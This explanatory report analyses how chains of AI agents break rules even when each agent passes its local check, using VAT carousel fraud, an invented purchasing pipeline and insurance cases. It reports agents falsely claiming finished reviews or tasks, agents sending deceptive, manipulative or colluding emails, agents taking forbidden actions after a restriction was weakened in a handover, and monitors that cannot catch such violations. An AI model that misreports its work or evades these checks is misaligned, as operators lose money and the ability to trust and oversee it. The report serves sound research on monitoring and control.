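Adding more monitors doesn't help unless one of them has the information needed to detect the violation. Schneider shows that several monitors running side by side enforce only the combination of their separate rules. If ten monitors each cap a single purchase at $100, they guarantee that no purchase exceeds $100, but adding more of them would not limit total spending for the day.

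### Rules that one trace cannot settle

Some rules can't be checked even with the complete trace of a run. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) give the example of a limit on the average response time over all runs of a system. One slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast, so no run can be judged without the rest. They call rules about sets of runs hyperproperties, unlike trace properties, which each run meets or breaks on its own.

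Confidentiality rules are often of this type. The classic one is noninterference, which says that the actions of users with secret access must not affect what other users observe. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Since 0 and 1 are both possible whatever the secret is, the possible outputs don't depend on it. A program that always outputs the secret bit breaks the rule, but the first program could have produced any of the same outputs, so someone who sees a single 1 can't tell which program it came from.

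Pandey and colleagues apply this to an assistant that schedules meetings. The user lets it reveal when they are free or busy, but not why. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant proposes slot 10. In another, the same slots are free, but the busy one is a confidential job interview, and the assistant proposes slot 11. Each proposal is acceptable on its own. The violation is that the proposal changed with the hidden reason, which someone can detect only by comparing the two runs.

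The researchers deduce from this that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violations of this kind. Every run is compliant when taken alone, so any alarm would be a false one. Nine language models judged such runs step by step, in 30 trials each. Eight never blocked anything in the leaking runs, and the ninth did so in three trials, compared with one for a harmless control. When shown both runs together, eight of the nine recognised the violation every time, and the other, Llama 4 Maverick, did so in 17 of 30 trials. The researchers had constructed these runs for the purpose. When they looked for the same leak in an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, they found none in 80 trials, so the blind spot is proven but has not yet been shown to cause a problem in that agent.

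Carousel fraud and the three $90 purchases don't have this extra difficulty. One complete trace, with all the payments in it, is enough to establish either violation. The obstacle in both cases is getting that trace to whoever applies the rule.

In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, McLean (1994) found that connecting two systems that each have a confidentiality guarantee can preserve or break it, depending on the guarantee and the connection. Many guarantees survive when one system feeds the next, but some of them fail once the second system can also send output back to the first. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference survives connection without feedback, and gave a way to connect systems that preserves it when there is feedback.

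These theorems are about information reaching people who shouldn't have it, and they don't carry over to sums of money. They give some basis for avoiding loops in agent pipelines to protect confidentiality, but a series of purchases can exceed a spending limit without any loop. They also don't explain why goods circulate in a carousel fraud, which costs the treasury just as much if the goods never return to the first seller.

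### When local checks are enough

Dividing a limit into fixed shares can make local checks sufficient. If five agents share a daily budget of $250 and each may spend $50, the total can't exceed $250, and each agent's monitor only needs to track that agent's spending. The drawback is that an agent that needs a $60 part can't buy it, even on a day when the other four spend nothing. Schneider describes this trade-off in general terms, noting that a stricter rule always enforces the weaker one it implies but may also forbid harmless runs, and that the strictest rule forbids everything. Fixed shares also assume a fixed number of agents. If the pipeline can start a sixth agent with its own $50, total spending can exceed $250.

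Another option is to send every event a rule concerns through a single component. Schneider notes that this makes enforcement simpler, since only that component has to be trusted and there is less communication. If a company routes every purchase through one payment service, the service can keep the total and apply the daily limit itself. But all the agents then have to wait for that service, and none of them can be allowed to pay any other way. This option isn't available when the events belong to different companies, as in VAT.

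Sometimes it is enough to move the gate to the end, after the quantity it tests has stopped changing. Kurady and colleagues accept this for a single quantity but argue that it fails for several, because different quantities become final at different steps. That seems too pessimistic, since their own remedy is to recompute the quantities just before the workflow commits to a decision, when all of them are final. They are right that this last gate must have every rule and all the evidence behind each figure, so it is no longer a local check. Keeping that evidence takes storage, recomputing from it takes time, and if an earlier step deleted any of it, no later check can recover it.

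The most flexible approach is to keep the relevant facts attached to the data. Wu and Gong label information at its source, and anything an agent derives from it inherits the label. When the marketing agent turns the note about Titan into "recent stability improvements", the secret name disappears but the label stays, so a check on the outgoing email can still block it. If an agent combines several sources, the result carries all their labels. Wu and Gong prove that these labels may overstate the restrictions on a text but never understate them.

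Overstating restrictions causes false alarms. The check would stop an email that mentions stability improvements even if the email reveals nothing about Titan. In a long pipeline that keeps merging sources, a large share of the output could carry restrictions that no longer matter. The guarantee also requires that some department has recorded every restriction in a form the system can read. A restriction that exists only in somebody's head or in an unprocessed document never becomes a label.

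Wu and Gong's proof that distributed checks catch everything a central one would has another gap. It assumes that a single department's records are enough to show each violation. That assumption holds for Titan, where one confidentiality agreement is enough. It fails for Spera's example if one department knows about u₁ and another about u₂, unless both facts reach the same check. It also fails for the three $90 purchases, because they never merge into a single document that could show their total.

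For rules that can only be checked by comparing runs, Pandey and colleagues suggest withholding the sensitive facts from the agent. A scheduling assistant that receives only free and busy times can't reveal the reason for an appointment, so there is no need to check whether it did. It also can't use the reason to help the user, for example by leaving a gap after an interview.

In VAT, the equivalent of a travelling label would be an invoice with proof that the seller had paid the tax. B couldn't supply one when it sold the phones to C, and neither could an honest trader in its place, because the tax wasn't due until the end of the quarter.

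## An agent pipeline built like a carousel, and the limits of the comparison

An AI agent can end up in the position of B, the missing trader, if its operator lets it vouch for work it hasn't finished. The purchasing pipeline below has this flaw. It is an example invented for this report and designed to follow the carousel closely.

### Ten suppliers, four checks

A company is about to pay ten new suppliers a total of €300,000. Its policy forbids paying a supplier it hasn't vetted. Vetting means confirming that the supplier exists, owns the bank account on its invoice, and isn't on any sanctions list. A vetting agent runs these checks, a forwarding agent prepares the payment requests, and a payment agent sends the money at the end of the day.

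The checks usually take three minutes per supplier, and the vetting agent's session lasts 40 minutes, which is normally enough for ten suppliers. The company lets the vetting agent sign an attestation for all ten at the start so that the forwarding agent doesn't have to wait. The condition is that the vetting agent finishes the checks and withdraws the name of any supplier that fails. One morning the public registries respond slowly, the checks take nine minutes per supplier, and the session ends while the agent is checking the fifth supplier.

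| Time | Step | Local check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Vetting agent signs the attestation and starts work | Its credential is valid and all ten names are there | Pass |
| 9:02 | Forwarding agent attaches the attestation to ten payment requests | The signature is genuine and the names match | Pass |
| 9:40 | Vetting agent's session ends | The session kept to its time limit | Pass |
| 17:00 | Payment agent pays the suppliers | Each request has an attestation and matches an invoice | Pass |

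Nobody withdraws the attestation, because the only agent with that job has gone.

| Suppliers | Payments (€) | Total (€) | Vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 18,000; 42,000; 25,000; 15,000 | 100,000 | Complete |
| 5 to 10 | 60,000; 35,000; 20,000; 48,000; 12,000; 25,000 | 200,000 | Never completed |

The rule that fails has the same form as the one for VAT. For each supplier i, let R(i) be 1 if a payment relied on the attestation, T(i) be 1 if the attestation covers that supplier, and P(i) be 1 if the agent completed the vetting. Otherwise each is 0. The global rule is

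R(i) ≤ P(i).

The payment agent tests whether R(i) ≤ T(i), which holds for all ten suppliers. No step tests whether T(i) ≤ P(i), which is false for suppliers 5 to 10. Across the batch, R adds up to 10 and P to 4, so the pipeline relied on six more attestations than it performed checks, and €200,000 has gone to unvetted suppliers. The comparison has to be made supplier by supplier, because if the vetting agent had also checked six suppliers that the company wasn't paying, both totals would be 10 and wouldn't reveal the problem.

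VAT law does something similar to accepting a signature before the work is done, since a buyer's right to deduct arises when the tax becomes chargeable, not when the seller pays it. In *Optigen* (2006), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Communities, British officials had refused refunds to exporters of computer chips because of fraud elsewhere in their supply chains. One exporter, Fulcrum, had made nine purchases that looked to it just like the hundreds of others it made that quarter. When it bought the chips, the missing trader hadn't yet gone missing and might still have paid. The court held that each transaction must be judged on its own merits, so a trader kept its right to deduct despite fraud elsewhere in the chain if it neither knew of the fraud nor had any means of knowing. At 9:02 the forwarding agent is in much the same position as Fulcrum, because it is relying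 on a promise that nobody has broken yet.

### Reporting unfinished work as done

In a more blatant version of the example, the vetting agent checks only four suppliers but signs a statement that it vetted ten. The statement is false from the start, like the invoice of a sham seller, who commits an offence under Italian law by issuing it. The forwarding agent still accepts the statement because it checks only the signature and the names.

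There is good evidence that agents make such statements. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review, such as the code of a billing service, and recorded which files each agent opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs it claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that opened every file missed 32.4%.

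Those rates come from five scenarios, which the researchers made demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so a company can't use them to estimate how often its own vetting agent would overclaim. But they show that an agent's attestation is weak evidence that the work took place, even when nobody has tampered with the agent or told it to lie.

Part of the work can also be sound. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded its changes to the wrong place, so the requested update never arrived. A second model that reads the agent's report or record of actions may miss the failure. On one set of tasks in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), the best AI judge scored 0.54 at telling real successes from false ones, where 0.5 is guessing.

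### Matching the parts

| Carousel | Agent pipeline | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Attestation | The next party can act on it without seeing the payment or work behind it |
| VAT number | Agent credential | Identifies a participant but doesn't guarantee its conduct |
| Border | Organisational boundary | Separates the records that someone would need to compare |
| Missing trader | Ended session | Leaves an obligation with nobody to meet it |
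| Buffer | Forwarding agent | Handles its own step correctly and lengthens the chain |
| Refund | Irreversible action, here a payment | Turns a paper claim into money gone |
| Tax authority | Pipeline operator | Sets the global rule and bears the loss |

A credential establishes who may act, but Liu and Yu (2026) point out in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* that it need not tie that agent to what it later produces. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends identity documents that are valid for minutes, using a procurement agent as its example. This is sensible because a thief can't use a stolen one for long. But some agents are equally short-lived, and *AI Identity* (2026) notes that they may start and finish faster than a conventional login session. An agent may therefore no longer exist by the time anyone questions how it was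 vetted.

The finished work may not settle the question either. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that a saved change to software code doesn't show whether the company's rules were in force when an agent wrote it, or whether anyone checked. A completed payment likewise shows nothing about the vetting.

Forwarding agents already exist. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 includes a review by another of the company's models, which compared a draft of the safety assessment with internal records. The review mentions preliminary measurements suggesting that Opus 5 can relay claims from subagents, the agents it delegates work to, without verifying them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and plans to study such settings. The card doesn't report how often Opus 5 does this.

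Checking the previous agent's signature wouldn't solve this. If agent A has verified B's attestation and B has verified C's, it doesn't follow that A can trust C. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), that depends on exactly what each agent claimed and whether B had authority to vouch for others, and there is no complete method for working it out. The survey covers attestations about which software ran on protected hardware. A claim that someone properly vetted a supplier is vaguer, so it is probably harder to pass along safely.

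The worked example has no equivalent of the border, because one company runs all three agents. It would have one if an outside firm supplied the vetting agent. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) describes a cloud provider that receives a genuine request from a customer's agent but can't see what the employee originally asked for. The customer can supply a log but also controls it, and a valid signature on the log doesn't prove that the events happened or that the record is complete.

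### Where the comparison breaks down

A carousel has organisers who want the treasury to lose money. In *Revenue & Customs v Livewire Telecom Ltd*, an English case about such refunds, the court described the missing trader's failure to pay as dishonest. The vetting agent had no such intent and ran out of time. Without intent there are fewer clues, because nobody sells below cost to share the proceeds and there is no profit to trace to a bank account. But there is also no opponent who adds buffers or switches to contra-trading when inspectors get close. On balance this probably makes detection easier, since a check that works once should go on working.

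But agents can behave badly without being told to deceive. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. The agents were told to run their businesses profitably, and their instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited deception. The researchers' main classifier labelled 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, mostly for false factual claims, which software could check against the simulator's records. The rest involved manipulation, collusion or threats. Agents that were short of stock were more likely to send such emails. The rate may not apply to the purchasing pipeline, because its three agents work for one company instead of competing. A dishonest outsider could also exploit an unintentional flaw in the pipeline, for instance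 by submitting a fake supplier's invoice on a day when the registries are slow.

The carousel also always costs the treasury money, while the pipeline only exposes the company to a risk of loss. If one new supplier in twenty were fake, the chance of at least one fake among the six unvetted suppliers would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The company would lose nothing in roughly three such batches out of four, and it might conclude that its procedure worked. The violation is harder to notice because often no money is missing to prompt an investigation.

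Tax owed is a sum, and B's €190,000 is either in the treasury's account or not, but many of the policies that companies give agents require judgement. The vetting agent might find that a supplier's name nearly matches one on a sanctions list and decide that they are different firms. People could agree that it ran the search and still disagree about whether it vetted the supplier properly. Kurady and colleagues accept that recomputing a result from the original evidence is sound only for objective quantities. For anything else, the checker has to interpret the policy itself, and if the checker and the agent are similar language models, they may make the same mistake and agree. This makes detection harder. Counting completed checks will catch searches that never happened but not careless ones. VAT also involves questions of judgement, such as whether an exporter could have known about the fraud,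 but they concern who should bear the loss, not how large it is.

Agents are far easier to create than companies. A ring needs new companies to play B, and each has to register for VAT, while an operator may start a new vetting session for every batch of payments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites surveys by the security company CyberArk that found several dozen machine identities for every human one in a typical enterprise, and it notes that agents can delegate to other agents. Both facts make detection harder for anyone who reviews cases by hand. A newly registered company with millions in sales deserves a closer look, but newness doesn't work as a warning sign for agent sessions because every session is new.

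Speed can help or hinder an operator trying to stop the payment. In the carousel, B's tax may fall due months after its sale, by which time the refund has gone out. In the pipeline, the vetting agent defaulted at 9:40, more than seven hours before the payment, so an operator who looked at any time that afternoon could have found six unfinished checks. The operator could also have started another agent to complete them, whereas a treasury can't appoint someone else to pay B's tax. But if the payment agent had sent the money at 9:05, there would have been no default to find yet, and the operator would have been in the same position as the treasury.

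An operator's biggest advantage over a tax authority is that it can log everything its own agents do. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) saved each answer from three agents working in sequence on 673 multiple-choice questions, and could identify which agent had introduced an error that survived to the end by comparing their answers with the correct one. The operator of the purchasing pipeline has a simpler task because it doesn't need to know the right answer, only whether the log contains a completed set of searches for each supplier.

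In practice, many companies don't have such a log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. Every agent in a chain may have a valid identity even though the link to the task a person authorised has been lost. *Auditable Agents* (2026) lists what an auditor needs to reach a verdict: the action, its circumstances, a policy clear enough to test the action against, the component responsible, and some assurance that nobody has altered the record. For the purchasing pipeline, a list of payments would supply only the first. Logging makes detection much easier, but only if the operator has decided in advance what to record, and it helps less once part of the work happens in another organisation.

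### Chains with and without a defaulter

The carousel and the purchasing pipeline both contain a defaulter, a participant that passes its local check and then fails to do what it owed. B owed tax, and the vetting agent owed six more checks. Before the default, there may be nothing to find. Afterwards, two records disagree, because the invoice shows tax that the treasury never received, or the attestation covers a supplier with no completed search. Someone who compares the two records at that point can find the violation and say who caused it. The false attestation is similar, except that the records disagree from the beginning.

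In other chains, no agent ever defaults. The agent that made three $90 purchases owed nothing afterwards, so waiting until the end of the month wouldn't reveal a default. An investigator can establish that the chain broke a rule but, as Kurady and colleagues note, can't fairly blame one agent when only the order of the steps determines which one puts the chain in violation.

A small change to the purchasing pipeline produces such a chain. Suppose the registries respond normally and the vetting agent finishes all ten checks on time. The payment agent may send up to €75,000 to any vetted supplier. Company policy also requires a director's approval when payments to new suppliers exceed €250,000 in a day, but no step adds up these payments. They still come to €300,000, so the company has broken its own policy. Comparing attestations with completed checks would not reveal the violation, because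 there are ten of each.

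## Four ways a chain breaks a rule when no agent does

In the last version of the purchasing pipeline, no participant breaks a rule. Kurady and colleagues divide chains like this into four types: authority creep, threshold laundering, cumulative sum violations and context collapse.

The authors illustrate each type with an invented case, three from insurance and one from office purchasing. Three of the four authors give addresses at runctrl.ai. They build governance software, and their paper includes a design for a detector that covers all four types, so they have an interest in showing that simpler fixes fail.

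### Authority creep

The first case is the underwriting pipeline whose gate sends an application to a higher authority if three or more exceptions remain. Its first component flags four exceptions: an expired certificate, an address that seems to cover two locations, an unclassified past loss, and a floor area that differs between documents.

Three later components each remove one flag. The first, which standardises property details, finds that the two locations are the same property under a corrected address. The second matches the unclassified loss to a claim already on file and deletes it as a duplicate. The third finds that the floor areas differ by less than the 5% the policy tolerates. The gate receives a count of one, which is below the threshold of three, and lets the application through.

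None of the three components has the authority to decide who reviews an application, but their combined removals determine it. Each has a record of the reason for its own removal, but not of how many flags the others removed. The gate receives the final count without the four original flags.

Whether this is a violation depends on the removals. Kurady and colleagues distinguish correcting an error, which has one right answer, from making a judgement call, which a reasonable person could have made differently. Deleting a record that a software glitch created twice is a correction, and they don't count it as authority creep. Their own example is weak by that test, because whether two locations are the same property and whether two records describe the same loss are questions of fact, and the policy sets the 5% tolerance. If all three removals were right, the application had one real exception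 and should have passed the gate.

The example works only if at least two of the removals were open to dispute, since the gate should then have counted at least three exceptions. A removal could easily be disputable if, for instance, the past loss matched the earlier claim in date and cause but not in amount. Detecting authority creep therefore requires someone to judge whether each deletion was sound, rather than just count the deleted flags.

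The gate is already at the end of the pipeline. If the insurer moved it to the start, the gate would count all four flags, but it would also escalate every application with a few false alarms. The insurer added the later components partly so that its reviewers wouldn't have to check such applications.

### Swapping two steps changes the culprit

If an investigator blames the component that took the count below three, the order in which the components ran determines which one is blamed.

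| Order of removals | Count after each | Removal that takes the count below three |
|---|---|---|
| Address, duplicate loss, floor area | 3, 2, 1 | Duplicate loss |
| Duplicate loss, floor area, address | 3, 2, 1 | Floor area |
| Floor area, address, duplicate loss | 3, 2, 1 | Address |

The component that runs second always gets the blame, even though all three do the same thing to the same evidence in every row. Kurady and colleagues count a violation as authority creep only if no single removal is enough to cause it, which they call the no-culprit property. Here, any single removal would leave three flags, and the gate would still escalate the case.

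Another way to assign blame is to ask whether the violation would have happened without a particular step. If the pipeline had only two removals, both would be to blame under this test, because undoing either one would bring the count back to three. With three removals, none is to blame under this test, because undoing any one brings the count back only to two.

The person or company most plausibly to blame is whoever let three components delete flags and gave the gate only the total. How far the law should hold them responsible is a separate question.

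### Threshold laundering

The same insurer has a rule that an underwriting manager must see any application with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years before anyone quotes a price. The applicant's loss history arrives in several documents. The first shows losses of $210,000, which is under the limit, so the gate correctly sends the application for an automatic quote. A second document then adds a closed claim of $75,000 from the same five years. The total is now $285,000, but the gate has already run, and the insurer quotes without a referral.

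The gate can't apply its rule to the $75,000 because it doesn't have that figure. The step that reads the second document has the figure but doesn't have the rule. It only has to check that it has read the claim correctly and that the date falls within the five years.

The order of steps matters here in a way it doesn't in authority creep. If the two documents swap places, the gate tests $75,000 and the $210,000 later takes the account over the limit, so the violation remains but a different document triggers it. If the gate instead comes after the second document, it tests $285,000 and refers the case, which prevents the violation. This suggests that the fault lies in the gate's placement.

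For this account, then, the insurer should simply run the gate last. But it is hard to know when all the documents are in, because previous insurers and claims offices send theirs separately and nothing in the pipeline shows whether another is on its way. The insurer can run the gate immediately before it quotes, but a claim notice that arrives the next morning will still take the account over the limit. The insurer therefore needs some right to reopen the quote, or it has to wait before quoting and risk losing the customer. Tax authorities face much the same choice when they decide whether to hold back an exporter's refund until its suppliers' tax is due.

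Running the gate last does not prevent the other types of violation. In authority creep and context collapse, the deciding step already comes last, and in a cumulative sum violation, there is no gate on the total to move.

### Cumulative sums and split bank deposits

The three $90 purchases of office supplies that broke a daily limit of $250 are a cumulative sum violation. Each purchase check includes the price of that purchase but not the day's total.

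The quantities can be of different kinds. Kurady and colleagues also describe a loan application in which the applicant's verified income, the amount requested and the ratio of debt to income each pass their own test. Together they imply a credit risk high enough to require a referral, but no component calculates the combined score.

Kurady and colleagues compare this type with structuring, the crime of splitting a large cash transaction into smaller ones to avoid a report to the authorities. American financial institutions must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. *Currency Transaction Reporting*, a 2003 ruling by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, deals with a case very similar to the office supplies example. A customer gives $7,000 in cash to a local agent (a person or shop, not software) of a money transfer company, and on the same day gives another $7,000 to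 a different agent of the same company. Neither agent knows about the other transaction, but the company knows about both. FinCEN decided that the company had to report them as one transaction because it knew the total.

The regulation in force in August 2026 has the same structure. According to *Aggregation*, a page of the eCFR, the official online collection of US federal regulations, several cash transactions count as one, whatever the customer's motive, if the institution knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a business day.

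The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* covers only people who act "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. An AI agent that buys paper, toner and a chair mat because the office needs them has no such purpose. The rule on adding up transactions is therefore a closer parallel than the structuring offence, which Kurady and colleagues cite.

The law needs both because a rule that adds up transactions has to have a cutoff. A customer who deposits $7,000 on Monday and $7,000 on Tuesday stays under the daily reporting threshold, but is still structuring if they chose separate days to avoid the report. A daily spending limit for an agent has the same gap, since two $90 purchases just before midnight and one just after would comply. If the timing was accidental, checking the agent's purpose wouldn't close the gap, but the company could apply the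 limit to any 24-hour period instead of each calendar day.

The comparison is imperfect in two other ways. First, depositing more than $10,000 in cash is legal and only triggers a report, whereas the company's daily limit forbids the spending. (The threshold may change, since the Treasury was considering higher reporting thresholds for banks in September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).) Second, the duty to report depends on the institution knowing about the separate transactions. If a company's software approves each purchase and keeps no record of it, there may be nobody who knows the total.

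### Context collapse

In the fourth case, an underwriter must review any account flagged for referral before the insurer commits. Each stage passes on a summary of what it received. The original application contains five facts that matter to the decision.

| Fact in the application | After merging with outside data | In the risk profile | In the underwriter's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear type of business, with very different rates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
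| Unverified sprinkler certificate | No | No | No |
| Large past loss, under investigation | Yes | Only the amount, $180,000 | No |
| Gap in cover between previous insurers | Yes | No | No |
| Pending lawsuit, mentioned by the broker | Yes | No | No |

Kurady and colleagues' text and table are inconsistent about the risk profile. The table leaves the type of business out of the profile but includes it in the underwriter's file, though a summary of the profile could hardly contain a detail the profile lacks. The account above follows the text, which is consistent.

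Each omission has a reason. The outside data already includes a rating for fire protection, so the sprinkler certificate looks redundant. The pricing formula has no input for the gap in cover or the lawsuit. "Under investigation" disappears because the profile has a field for the amount of a loss but not for doubts about it. The underwriter reads the final file carefully and approves the account, although the full application supported a referral.

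The program that checks each summary can compare it only with the document the previous stage passed on. It therefore checks the underwriter's file against the risk profile, without access to the application. In Kurady and colleagues' illustrative scoring, the three summaries depart from their inputs by 0.06, 0.08 and 0.07, all within the permitted tolerance. The final file departs from the application by 0.19, which is enough to change the decision.

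A more sceptical underwriter might ask for the original, but one who works only from the file would make the same mistake, because it contains no sign of a lawsuit or an investigation.

Kurady and colleagues support this type with one experimental figure: the share of facts that give context falls from 25% to 9% after a single compression. The figure comes from *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which is about investment, not insurance. The study used 300 management discussions from the quarterly filings of large American companies and 297 transcripts of earnings calls. Language models shortened each text in one pass to a fixed number of bullet points, about 4% of the original length. Two other models then read either the original or the summary and judged whether it was bearish, neutral or bullish.

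When the judging models read summaries written by GPT-5.4 mini instead of the full filings, their verdict changed for 31.5% of the filings. Some of that is noise, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. When the models reread the full filings, their verdict changed in 7.0% of cases. For the earnings calls, the figures were 24.9% with summaries and 5.7% on rereading.

Lee and colleagues examined what the summaries had lost by splitting the filings into individual facts and labelling each one as headline, context or boilerplate. Context included caveats, comparisons and offsetting items. It made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in the summaries, so context facts were less than a third as likely to survive as other facts. The loss was milder in the earnings calls, which are shorter. The figure that Kurady and colleagues quote therefore describes a single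 handover in which one kind of document was drastically compressed, not a chain.

The researchers also tested whether missing context was to blame by adding some of the omitted facts back to summaries that had changed the verdict. Adding context facts restored the original verdict for 37% of these filings, compared with 16–19% for the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts. Lost context evidently contributes to changed decisions, but restoring it wasn't enough for most of these filings. The judges were language models, so an experienced underwriter or analyst might react differently.

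### Would longer summaries help?

If summaries lose too much, an insurer could allow longer ones. Kurady and colleagues, citing Lee and colleagues, reply that changed decisions "barely move" as summaries get longer. Lee and colleagues report a weaker result. In their test of 150 documents with one judging model, changed verdicts remained well above the level caused by rereading as summaries varied from 5 to 40 bullet points. At a fixed length, asking the model to keep the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret each point reduced changed verdicts for the filings from 31.5% to 21.2%.

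Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested a chain of summaries using 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one version, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its full history. In the other, eight agents played one round each, and each passed the next only a note of up to 300 characters, which was enough to state all the rules of any game. All six models learned less in the chain. For most of them, the eight agents learned about as much as a single agent did in four rounds.

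Longer notes greatly improved the scores of GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the stronger models. On the ten games where its score dropped most, it averaged 1.65 out of 5 with 300-character notes, compared with 4.24 for the single agent. Notes of 1,500 characters raised the average to 3.83, and 3,000 characters raised it no further. With 300-character notes, the average still reached 3.47 when the writer of each note could read the full record of every earlier round, so most of this model's loss came from writing summaries of summaries. For GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, repeated summarising accounted for only 40% of the loss. That model was also worse at condensing a full record.

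Longer summaries therefore seem more useful than Kurady and colleagues allow, though access to the original can help nearly as much without the extra length. The effect may be different in insurance, because Liu's agents mostly failed to pass on rules they hadn't yet worked out, while the underwriting pipeline drops facts that someone had already written down.

Kurady and colleagues also consider requiring each summary to lead to the same decision as its source, but they say nobody can run this check because it means deciding the case twice at every handover. Lee and colleagues, however, made this comparison for hundreds of documents, with language models as judges. They also describe a commercial forecasting product that routinely makes the comparison and keeps the original text when a discrepancy remains. The check is possible, but somebody has to keep the original and pay for a model to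 read it, which gives up part of the saving the summaries were meant to provide.

### Restrictions that disappear in paraphrase

A summary can also drop a restriction on who may receive the information. Wu and Gong call this semantic laundering. If the research department's note about its secret project, Titan, reaches the marketing agent unchanged, a filter that blocks outgoing email containing the word "Titan" will prevent the leak.

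The filter stops working once other agents have reworded the note. "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication" becomes "Resolved authentication issue in flagship project", which becomes "Improved login security". Each version is a fair paraphrase of the one before. The marketing agent was never given the restriction, and it can't look it up without the project's name.

Wu and Gong define the loss in terms of sets. Let L(t) be the restrictions attached to a text t, and let φ(t) be a paraphrase of it. Laundering has happened if

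L(φ(t)) ⊂ L(t),

which means that the paraphrase has lost at least one restriction and gained none, although the meaning survives.

That last condition is doubtful in their example. A customer who reads "Improved login security" learns nothing about Titan, so losing the restriction may be harmless. The danger is clearer when the secret is in the content rather than the name. If "Titan launches in March" became "our flagship product launches in March", the sentence would pass the filter and still reveal the launch date.

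A handover can also mention a restriction but no longer present it as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must not send out a document until the security team has approved it. A reviewing agent correctly notes that the approval is missing. The handover still mentions the approval but calls it a formality that can follow later, and the next agent acknowledges this and tries to send the document. A checker that only looked for a mention of the missing approval would accept this handover, while a careful one would reject it for misstating the policy.

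Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 trials of this kind on invented office tasks. When the handover included the reviewer's full finding, the next agent never took the forbidden action. Handovers that left the next agent to sort out the approval weakened the requirement 76.7% of the time, and the agent took the forbidden action 60.8% of the time. A simulated series of summaries weakened the requirement more often, in 97.2% of handovers, but the agent took the forbidden action in only 31.9%.

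These rates don't show how often ordinary pipelines lose restrictions, because the researchers chose styles of handover they expected to cause trouble. A single model response also produced the whole series of summaries. In a further test with weakened handovers and no repair, the agent took the forbidden action in 81.2% of trials. Stating which approval was missing reduced this only to 73.4%, while explicitly labelling the task as blocked reduced it to zero. Part of that difference comes from the agent's instructions, which told it to stop for an explicit block but proceed if there was only a caveat.

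## What experiments and incidents show

In a compositional violation, every agent passes its local check, but few experiments on groups of AI agents ensure that this condition holds. Many of the failures researchers report involve an agent that lied, ignored an objection or had enough information to know it was acting wrongly.

### Eight models in an invented company

Wu and Gong turned the problem in their Titan example into a benchmark. They invented a company with 17 agents in seven departments and wrote 200 workflows for it. In 160 of these, carrying out the task breaks company policy. The other 40 are legitimate tasks that look similar. Each agent's instructions covered only the data rules that someone in its department would know, so the engineering agent's instructions, for example, left out the rules of human resources and finance. No message or tool result carried a label such as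 "confidential", and the prompts told the agents to get the task done.

The middle column below shows how many of the 160 violating workflows each model went ahead with.

| Model | Overall violation rate | Rate implied by the breakdown into types |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.2% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.6% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1% | 23.8% |
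| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | incomplete |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 88.1% | incomplete |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97.5% | incomplete |

The last column is included because the published figures are inconsistent. Wu and Gong also give each model's rate for nine types of violation. Weighting those rates by the number of cases of each type should reproduce the overall rate, but it gives a lower one for all five models with a complete breakdown. For Opus 4.6, the overall rate corresponds to 22 workflows and the breakdown to 6, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The overall rates are therefore a rough guide at best. The ranking is also uncertain, since GPT-4.1 does slightly better than Sonnet 4.6 on the breakdown.

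Wu and Gong report that violations were concentrated where data crossed from one department to another, but they don't publish separate rates for workflows that crossed departments and those that didn't. The pattern is plausible because data can reach another department without the rule that protects it, as in the Titan example.

Most models found side channels the hardest type of violation to avoid. In these cases, an agent combines pieces of information that are harmless separately but together reveal something sensitive. No department's rules cover the combination, because no department has all the pieces. Opus 4.6 went ahead in 15% of these cases, and the other models with published figures did so in 60–85%.

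### How to read these rates

If an agent receives the same input in a harmful workflow and a harmless one, it has to treat both alike. Yet Opus 4.6 declined 86% of the violating workflows without knowing the rules they broke. Either those workflows contained clues, or the model also refused many legitimate workflows. Wu and Gong don't report how often each model refused the 40 legitimate workflows, so a low violation rate could reflect good judgement or just caution.

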